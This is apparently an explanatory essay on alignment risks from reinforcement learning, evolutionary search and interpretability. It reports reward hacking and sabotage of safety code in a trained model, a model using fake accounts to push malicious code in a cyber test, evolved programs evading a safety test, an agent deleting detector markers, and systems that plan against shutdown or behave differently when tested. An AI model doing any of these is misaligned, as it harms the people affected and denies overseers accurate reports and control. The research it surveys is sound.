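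Those lines would probably have to depend on more than outward behaviour. Byrnes calls such a reward "non-behaviourist" and suspects that the brain uses one, in which signals about what a person is thinking help determine how rewarding the moment is. For example, someone can enjoy choosing a present for a friend who will never learn who sent it. An ordinary reward function would reward the refund program for refunding an honest customer, whatever the program's reasons, while a non-behaviourist one might do so only if the program's internals represented the customer being better off when it chose the refund.

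This would remove the equivalence between being good and not getting caught, but only if the developers can measure the right thought. They would need to find that thought inside a network that keeps changing. A system rewarded for having the thought might also learn to have it while doing something else. Byrnes has no finished design and describes the problem as open.

### The "Era of Experience" and Byrnes's reply

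Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, are much more hopeful. They argue that human data limits AI, because a system that learns from human ratings can't find strategies that the raters don't appreciate. They cite AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, as an example of what experience adds. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

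They want future systems to learn from "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action and not from someone's opinion of it beforehand. A person who tastes a cake gives a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe doesn't. For the goal "improve my fitness", a reward network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken:

*R* = *w*₁ · (heart rate) + *w*₂ · (sleep) + *w*₃ · (steps)

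The system learns to maximise *R*, while a second, slower process adjusts the weights *w* according to how satisfied the user is. Silver and Sutton think this could gradually correct a bad reward function. In their example, if a system told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their alarm would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

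Within weeks, Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes agrees that such systems are coming but disputes that this plan would make them safe. A capable system could raise the step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, the sleep score by drugging the user, or the user's Spanish exam score by bribing the examiner. If satisfaction is the reward, it could force the user to report satisfaction. Byrnes tentatively reads the plan as a search over perhaps a hundred adjustable weights, and objects that adjusting them doesn't help if every setting is dangerous.

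Developers currently handle such failures by turning the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to make a lot of money, until a system can foresee being turned off and plan to avoid it. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger, since resisting shutdown gains a system little in the short term. But it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

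The disagreement is over whether signals of human alarm would reach the reward function early and undistorted. With a weak system they would, so Silver and Sutton's plan is a reasonable way to correct such a system's mistakes. But the plan includes nothing to keep those signals accurate once the system can manipulate them.

### Could a reward learner keep the human prior?

Byrnes's argument applies fully only to a system with no imitation in it, and developers may never build a powerful system of that kind. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to *Foom & Doom 2*, expects that if systems like MuZero return, developers will build language models into them. The change would then be gradual, and techniques such as preference training and interpretability would carry over. Another commenter expects developers to add the dangerous features to language models one at a time, which would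 give researchers partial versions to practise on, though the last step would still be frightening.

Developers could also train a brain-like learner directly to imitate people on a large scale. Byrnes says that the brain has no simple way to turn what it observes into what it does, because seeing someone's arm move is very different from sending a signal to one's own arm. Text avoids this difficulty because a system reads and writes words in the same form. Nothing obvious prevents a developer from first training such a learner to predict human writing and then training it with rewards, much as DeepMind trained AlphaGo to predict human moves before using rewards.

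Byrnes answers this too, arguing that imitation's safety benefits come with a limit on ability. If reward then supplies most of the skill, a smaller share of the system's motives comes from humans. Go partly supports this, since DeepMind stopped using human games as soon as it could do better without them. But Go has an exact reward. In refund work, human data is the main source of knowledge about what a refund is for, so a developer who dropped it might well get a worse product.

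### Evidence from current models

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published an Anthropic study of the effects of reward hacking. They trained a pretrained model on documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to those cheats. One cheat was to end the test program early with a signal that everything had passed. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Later preference training made it behave well in ordinary chat, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

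This fits Byrnes's forecast that rewarding success by any means makes models less trustworthy. The remedy fits the forecast less well. When the training prompt included a sentence permitting cheating in this exercise, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The same thing happened when researchers presented insecure code to GPT-4o as material for a course. In both cases, the harm and the remedy seem to have worked through the human-data prior, specifically what the model had learned from human text to associate with cheating. A learner that had never seen human text would have no such associations, so we can't assume that the same sentence would help.

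People who work with current models disagree about how well they behave. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, considers most of them "pretty well aligned". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, hide problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. We would expect reward training to cause trouble roughly there, since it is easier to look finished than to be finished on a hard task. Companies can reduce such behaviour once they notice it. A commenter on Byrnes's essay observed that Claude 4 gamed its tests much less than Claude 3.7 had. Byrnes expects companies to be able to fix visible cheating and fears hidden cheating, so falling rates of cheating are weak evidence against the forecast.

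A more serious case came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). According to Cyber Daily, AISI said the exercise was misconfigured and had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

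Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm, as we would expect from its human training data, but this didn't reliably stop it. Byrnes predicts such a gap between knowing and caring. This gap doesn't prove that reward was the cause, because Mythos 5 also learned from a great deal of human text, and people too do things they know to be harmful.

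Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's tests, but they more often said they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the attacks fell, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may have made the models less willing to attack, or they may behave better when they notice a test. A developer who rewards good behaviour in such tests would reward both tendencies.

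## What can be controlled when systems are produced by evolutionary search?

Evolutionary search varies a set of candidates, scores them, and copies the best ones to vary again. The small refund programs, for example, were selected for closing the most cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this with horse breeding, in which breeders pick the fastest animals as parents. Developers don't decide how the winning programs work, just as breeders don't decide which muscles make a horse fast.

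Developers control how candidates are scored, which changes are possible, and the environment the candidates run in. They also choose whether the search varies a network's weights or a program's source code, which largely determines what they can read afterwards.

### Evolving a network's weights

Evolution strategies (ES) are a common way to evolve weights. The program makes *N* copies of a network, adds random noise to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that went with high scores and away from the noise that went with low ones:

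θ ← θ + α · (1/*N*) Σ *z*ᵢ · εᵢ

Here θ is the list of weights and α sets the step size. Copy *i* has the weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ is a small number that scales down the random noise εᵢ. Its standardised score *z*ᵢ is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation.

Suppose a tiny refund network has two weights, and the program tests four copies on 100 cases each.

| Copy | Noise on weight 1 | Noise on weight 2 | Cases closed | *z* |
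|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | −0.5 | 82 | +1 |
| B | −0.8 | +0.3 | 78 | −1 |
| C | +0.4 | +1.0 | 82 | +1 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.4 | 78 | −1 |

For weight 1, the average of *z* times noise is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.6. For weight 2, it is (−0.5 − 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.4)/4 = 0.15. With α = 0.1, weight 1 rises by 0.06 and weight 2 by 0.015. Weight 1 moves further because higher values of it went with better scores across all four copies, while the evidence about weight 2 was mixed.

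Gradient descent needs a loss with a usable slope and a calculation that runs backwards through the network. Evolution strategies (ES) only run altered copies of the network and compare their scores, so any procedure that produces a number can supply the score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses this freedom to score a model's answer together with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Reinforcement learning can also use scores without a slope, but it usually explores by varying individual actions, while ES varies the whole network and then lets each copy act.

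### High scores for the wrong reasons

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories about evolutionary search producing something unexpected, received 90, and published 32. Many involve scores that seemed reasonable but led to unintended behavior. In the 1990s, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to walk and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

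Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump by scoring them on how high their centre of gravity rose. Some of the highest-scoring creatures were tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by each creature's lowest starting block, and the search produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which tipped over and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Either score would describe jumping well enough to a person who already knew what it was, but the search selected creatures only by their scores.

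GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code, shows that gaming a test takes little intelligence. It scored candidates by the number of tests they passed. When the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the score compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and the other candidates then received perfect scores. The refund program that marks its own cases "closed" interferes with its reward in a similar way. The program that deleted the files had no plan and no awareness of being scored, although people often imagine a cunning system when they discuss this danger.

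Candidates can also exploit the environment. In a 1997 student competition at noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by opening with a move very far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

In the most worrying case for alignment, programs evolved to evade a safety check. Charles Ofria was studying populations of self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed flat for a while, then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs.

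Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but programs evolved that randomly skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

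The check deleted the programs that were fast under test conditions, which left those that were fast only elsewhere. The programs needed no concept of a test for this to happen. A developer who discards every AI system that fails a fixed safety test applies the same kind of selection. The developer could also use Ofria's final remedy, monitoring systems in use, but this comes too late if a single failure does serious harm.

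### Reading what evolved

Evolved designs can be hard to understand even when people can see every part. Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip until it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature. When Thompson switched off the parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, because it depended on electromagnetic effects that the wiring diagram didn't show.

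Evolved code tends to fill up with instructions that do nothing. A mutation that changes one of these instructions does no damage, so programs with many of them have more offspring that still work, although length isn't part of their score. An inspector can safely delete the useless instructions, but has to identify them first.

Developers can also lose control of the search by letting it alter itself. In one experiment, researchers let the mutation rate evolve, expecting better results. Most mutations are harmful, so selection favoured lower and lower rates until both mutation and improvement stopped.

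### Evolution strategies for language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used ES to fine-tune language models of up to 8 billion weights with only 30 copies per step. Researchers had long assumed that ES couldn't handle billions of weights. On a number puzzle called Countdown, one 7-billion-weight model improved from 31% to 67% correct, compared with at most 55% under two common reinforcement learning methods.

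They also rewarded that model for short answers. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, such as "Red" for a question asking for a primary colour, so a wrong answer scored as well as a correct one of the same length. Under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the KL penalty was small or absent. ES reached a similar reward without a KL penalty and didn't produce such strings.

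Their explanation is that ES favours weights that still score well when noise is added. If a hack works only at one precise setting of the weights, it fails in most of the noisy copies, so their average score is low. They also suggest that reinforcement learning is more likely to find a hack by chance because it samples every token at random.

This should protect against fragile hacks but not robust ones. Lehman and colleagues describe a team at the University of Freiburg that used ES to play the Atari game Q\*bert. Its player exploited an unknown bug to score nearly a million points, when the previous record was about 24,000. A policy of approving every refund claim is also easy to reach and hard to disrupt with small changes to the weights, so ES would probably find it as readily as reinforcement learning does. The favourable result comes from one task and one model, with four runs for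 each setting.

Fine-tuning could also damage what a model learned earlier, including its safety training. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that ES moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did in the same number of steps, while performance on an earlier skill steadily declined. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that large weight changes don't have to cause forgetting. They found that a small share of the larger changes produced all the improvement, and that most of the rest had little effect. They also found that their models mostly kept their other abilities under suitable settings, and they attribute the earlier result to overfitting to a small training set.

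Ba and colleagues also found that ES preserved more of the variety in a model's answers than GRPO did. In 15 of 18 comparisons, models trained with GRPO on easy mathematics problems were less likely than the original models to produce at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. Models trained with ES did better than the originals on average. Both papers measured abilities, so a developer would still have to test whether honesty or caution survives this kind of training.

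### Language models that propose the changes

Random edits usually break a program, so evolving large programs used to be impractical. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions an early solution, Evolution through Large Models, in which a language model trained on code proposes the edits.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses evolutionary search to improve programs. The user writes a scoring function, supplies a simple working program, and marks the blocks of code that may change (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Language models see earlier programs with their scores and propose edits. The system then runs and scores each new program and stores it as a possible parent of later programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. It also sped up the training of the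 language model it was using.

AlphaEvolve's users have better controls than Sims had over simulated creatures. The marked blocks limit which code can change, and users can ask another language model to score qualities that are hard to define. Scoring simplicity, for example, should help limit junk code. Users still have to specify what they want, and in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) they typically supply the evaluator that scores the programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting their requests before they got valid solutions.

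In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an AI agent's own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is an improvement. Their system tests each change instead. It keeps an archive of agents and tends to pick parents that score well and have had few offspring. A chosen agent reviews records of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. Over 80 rounds, the share of software problems solved on a standard test rose from 20% to 50%. The team kept the underlying language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents fixed, and ran everything in isolated environments with time limits.

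In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on whether they avoided falsely reporting that the language model had used a tool. For example, the model might describe the results of tests it had never run. The scoring relied on a detector that checked for markers, which the agent's code recorded whenever the model really used a tool. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. The detector could no longer find false reports, but the model still made them. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, and report that it happened more often when the agents could see the detector's code.

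Because the code was readable, the team could compare two versions of the agent and see exactly which lines had disappeared. If the agent had evolved through changes to its weights, they would have seen a perfect score and had to discover the trick from its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a part that the agent can't modify and that can halt the rest, much as Lenat's team protected some of EURISKO's code. Some developers are instead letting systems modify more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes newer systems that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, guides its search by measuring how productive whole branches of the family tree are.

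Using language models to propose changes brings human data back into evolutionary search. A human engineer might have suggested the Darwin Gödel Machine's useful changes, such as letting the agent edit single lines or make several attempts and pick the best. But the model's training on human data affects only which changes it proposes, while the score determines which ones spread. Suppose 1 in 100 proposals is a cheat that earns a perfect score. The chance of at least one cheat is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%, in 80 proposals and over 99% in 500. Once a cheat appears, the search is likely to breed from it. A model that seldom proposes cheating is therefore much less reassuring in a long search than in a single conversation.

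### The analogy with human evolution

Evolutionary search can select programs that just happen to score well, but it could also produce a system that has goals and plans how to reach them. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes this argument, which also covers gradient descent, and calls such a system a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Human evolution is the standard example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few people have that as their aim. They want food, love and status, and many use contraception.

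A species that plans can cope with situations its ancestors never met, so selection can favour planning. But selection acts only on results, so any desires that led to enough children in the ancestral environment would have been sufficient. The worst case that Hubinger and colleagues discuss is deceptive alignment, in which a system with the wrong goal understands its training and behaves well to avoid being changed.

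Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that there are two steps between evolution and what a person does. Evolution produced innate drives such as hunger, and those drives shape a person's desires over a lifetime of learning. Either step can go wrong. A taste for sugar was useful until sugar became cheap, and a person with that taste may learn to crave one brand of biscuit. Byrnes understands Yudkowsky to expect the same two steps in AI, but disagrees because he expects programmers to write the reward function themselves. That would leave only the step from reward function to learned desires, which Byrnes thinks is "probably better" than having both, though still a serious problem.

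Byrnes's reply depends on how developers build the system. If they used evolutionary search to find the reward function, there would be two steps again, and they would have chosen only the score used to select reward functions. If they instead evolved the weights of a network that stops learning on release, there would be only one step.

Other critics think that human evolution tells us very little about AI. The researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution couldn't directly adjust what people learned during their lives, and that most of this learning died with them. Gradient descent adjusts the network that acts, so developers have far more direct influence. This weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that direct training gives a system the right goal, since the agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level was trained directly and still learned the wrong one.

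Selection also doesn't always produce a learner, even when researchers want one. In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, researchers tried to evolve networks that could learn which objects were edible. They changed which objects were edible every generation, so that the networks would have to learn this during their lives, but they always alternated food and poison. The winning networks had almost no connections and ignored the objects, eating every second item instead. A complicated task therefore won't produce a planner if a simpler strategy scores as well.

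### Selecting models on alignment tests

Developers select among AI systems even when they don't use an evolutionary algorithm, because they copy, adapt and build on the models that do well in tests. Two papers from 2026 model how this selection might affect AI systems over many generations.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, represents each model as a set of beliefs. Every belief has two numbers: its effect on an alignment test and its true value to the world. A "deceptive" belief is one that raises the test score but does harm, with no implication that the model intends to deceive. Models with higher scores contribute more copies to the next generation. If ρ is the correlation between the two numbers, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

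1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This gives 25% for a useless test (ρ = 0) and about 10% for a good one (ρ = 0.8). With the useless test, selection raised the average share to 35%. In another version, a tenth of the beliefs came from a group that typically scored well and did harm. The other groups also contained some deceptive beliefs, so the share of deceptive beliefs started above a tenth, and it ended at 32%. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but had little effect on its final state. Eicher found significant reductions in deception, without a loss of test performance, only by combining better evaluators, tests that changed over time and new mutations.

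The second model, from *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), concerns the environment that selects which agents reproduce. Each copy of an agent must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. A copy that always does the task has the best individual chance of reproducing, but if every copy does this, they all die out the first time the environment rewards the rule. Their chance of lasting ten generations is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

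If a share *p* of the copies does the task, long-run growth depends on

0.8 · ln *p* + 0.2 · ln(1 − *p*)

Setting the derivative, 0.8/*p* − 0.2/(1 − *p*), to zero gives *p* = 0.8. The population that grows fastest therefore takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. This result depends on all copies facing the same conditions and on the wrong choice leaving no offspring, a much harsher penalty than most AI models face.

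If people never reward the task action in some situation, such as paying a refund the program has identified as fraudulent, the best share of task actions there is zero. In a sandbox that rewards only finished tasks, selection favours agents that never follow the rule. Brennan and colleagues also study agents that learn the balance between the task and the rule from experience with people. Later training that rewards only the task gradually undoes this learning. Longer experience with people slows a full reversal, but violations can begin well before the reversal is complete.

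## Do interpretability methods carry over to other kinds of system?

Because selection can favour systems that behave well only in tests, developers also want to check what happens inside them. Researchers have developed methods for working out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Most of this work has used transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. How well each method would carry over to other kinds of system depends on what it requires.

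### Four methods and what they need

When a network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. A linear probe is a simple formula that detects a concept from these activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the refund network represents that goods are broken. They record the activations of two neurons while the network reads four messages, and label each message by hand.

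| Message | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Broken goods? | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp arrived cracked | 3 | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| Plate in pieces | 2 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Parcel two days late | 1 | 2 | No | −1 |
| Shirt in the wrong colour | 0 | 4 | No | −4 |

The average activations are (2.5, 1) for messages about broken goods and (0.5, 3) for the others. The difference, (2, −2), is a direction in which neuron 1 rises and neuron 2 falls, so the researcher scores each message by subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's. The two groups' average scores are 1.5 and −2.5, and the probe classifies a message as broken goods if it scores above the halfway point, −0.5. A new message with activations of 4 and 2 scores 2, so it is classified as broken goods.

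A real network has thousands of neurons, so the researcher would need many more messages and would have to test the probe on some that weren't used to fit it. Someone also has to know the right labels. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without labels. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations *x* from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time:

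*h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ),  *x̂* = *W*_d*h* + *b*_d

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and *h* lists how strongly each direction, or feature, is present. The loss penalises poor reconstruction and, through λ, the use of many features at once. A person or a language model then names each feature based on the inputs that activate it. OpenAI found GPT-4o's feature for morally questionable characters this way. The method can miss a concept that the network doesn't store as a direction.

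Activation patching tests whether a set of neurons affects the output. Suppose the refund network approves the cracked lamp and refuses the parcel that came two days late. The researcher reruns the late-parcel message but overwrites the two neurons with their values from the lamp message, 3 and 1. If the network now approves, those neurons influence its decision. Ablation is a cruder version that sets neurons to zero or to their average value. Both methods require the ability to intervene in the network and rerun it from the same starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, considers a feature scientifically useful only if researchers have both interpreted it and tested its causal effect.

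Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to a model's activations *x* to change its behaviour, giving *x* + α*v*. With *v* = (2, −2) and α = 1, the late parcel's activations change from (1, 2) to (3, 0), which the probe classifies as broken goods. If the rest of the network relies on the same direction, the model may approve the refund.

None of these methods depends on human text or gradient descent, so researchers could apply them just as well to a network whose weights came from evolutionary search.

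### Networks that are not transformers

For each new token, a transformer can use a mechanism called attention to draw on every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Recurrent networks instead keep a memory of fixed size and update it with each token. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests methods designed for transformers on two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV.

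Their most relevant test for alignment checked whether probes could do roughly what an overseer would want from a lie detector, which is to find the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. It used versions of Mamba that they had fine-tuned to answer wrongly when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". Probes trained only on easy questions with "Alice" could pick out the right answers to hard questions with "Bob", scoring above 70% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

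Steering worked too, though often less strongly than in transformers. The largest change in Mamba was 15 percentage points, in answers showing a survival instinct, while the largest in a similar transformer was 20 points. Paulo and colleagues could also steer models by changing their memory. They asked RWKV for a story about dogs, added a direction for "French, not English" to its memory just before the reply, and got a story in French.

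Some newer recurrent models store their memory as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and each token changes the whole grid. An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces lists of numbers, which don't fit into such an update. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, therefore designed features with the same shape as the update and tested them with a kind of patching, replacing one of the model's own updates with a feature and measuring how much the final prediction changed. In a small Qwen model, inserting the feature preserved the prediction better than deleting the update at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The figure for Mamba-2 was 88.1%. Young reports the same test in only one part of a larger Qwen model, where the features did no better than chance.

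Even when a method carries over, the new network may be harder to interpret. Nagaraj, Oruganti and Joshi (*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a small Mamba model and a small transformer called Pythia. Pythia had separate features for different formatting oddities, while Mamba combined unrelated ones in what the researchers call "junk drawer" neurons. They attribute this to Mamba's limited memory, but two small models of different sizes are too few to show that recurrent networks are generally harder to interpret.

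Diffusion language models often use transformers, but they write by starting with a text full of blanks and filling it in over many steps, revising as they go. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the usual method for sparse autoencoders was "not plug-and-play" for these models. The researchers had to decide whether to record activations at the blanks or at the visible words, and how to steer a model that processes the same text repeatedly. Steering then often worked better than in ordinary language models, typically scoring two to ten times as high in the later layers. Some of the advantage may come from steering the model at each of 30 steps.

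### A network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so nothing in its training favoured human ideas about the game. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its activations. But probes need labels, so they can find only concepts people already have.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack, using AlphaZero's own search instead of human labels. From any position, the search explores many sequences of moves and selects one. The team tried to find a direction in the network's activations that involved as few neurons as possible and along which positions in the selected sequence scored higher than those in a worse one. Such a direction might represent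 the reason for selecting that sequence.

For each direction, the team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions, then checked whether it chose the final version's moves in other examples of the same concept. This test eliminated 97.6% of the directions. The team dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't account for them consistently better than human games did.

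The researchers then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions, and in 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile.

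Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that the later puzzles were easier or that the grandmasters had simply learned to look for strange moves.

The result is encouraging because the method worked without any human data. But the team could describe the concepts only roughly, and the grandmasters learned them from examples. They could also treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer, because it plays chess better than anyone. A safety inspector who found an unfamiliar concept in the refund network couldn't assume that the network's decisions were right, because the inspection is meant to check whether they are.

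Finding familiar concepts in a network can also mislead an inspector. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its play. An inspector who found only the early representations might wrongly conclude that the network chooses moves as a person would.

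### What a wiring diagram reveals about a brain

With a complete wiring diagram of a brain, researchers can trace routes from the eye to the muscles and guess which neurons work together. For a simple behaviour such as a fly's feeding reflex, they can also predict some of the neurons' activity.

The diagram contains no activations, so it can't be used to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder. A similar diagram of the refund network would show that neuron 1 connects to the output, but not that it responds to broken goods. A brain's diagram also leaves out influences that don't travel along the connections, such as hormones.

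With a living brain, researchers can record some neurons, and the person can label the recordings by reporting what they see or feel. Researchers can also stimulate neurons, a crude form of steering. They can't do a clean patching experiment, because they can't return the brain to exactly an earlier state.

A working emulation would remove that obstacle, because researchers could copy its whole state and rerun it with one change. All four methods should then apply, though nobody has tried them on anything so large. If the emulation's rules were slightly wrong, the experiments would explain the emulation but not the person it was based on.

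### Networks trained to be readable

Developers could train networks that are easier to interpret instead of developing better tools. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and it was harder for the network to spread a concept across many neurons.

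They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they froze as many parts as possible at their average activation, leaving the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one signal marks the position of any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head finds the marked position and copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

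The team also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. A very long list should dilute that average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that findings about a readable model can apply to others.

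Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. So they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect.

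People can find small circuits in a model without understanding the whole model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set individual weights to zero and had a language model describe the kinds of text where this changed the predictions. They accepted a description only if it also held for new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights had an accepted description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. That is a large improvement, but most of the non-zero weights remain unexplained, and the descriptions cover when a weight matters, not everything it does.

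### Turning networks into programs

If researchers could convert a network into ordinary code, they could inspect it as they would a hand-written program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automates this conversion for small recurrent networks. The method finds about the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and looks for integers or bits stored in its memory. For example, if a neuron in the memory only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, these equal 1.5*k* + 0.2 for *k* = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the neuron is storing the integer *k*. The method then searches for a short formula that updates these integers and writes that formula in Python.

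It produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't solve by writing code from examples. All 62 were simple operations on lists of numbers, and Michaud and colleagues had excluded any task their networks couldn't learn perfectly.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extended the idea to small transformers, using a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. They directly translated one four-layer model, which finds the most frequent character in a string, into a program of 16,201,616 lines. They then reduced the program to three lines by removing everything that made little difference to the output.

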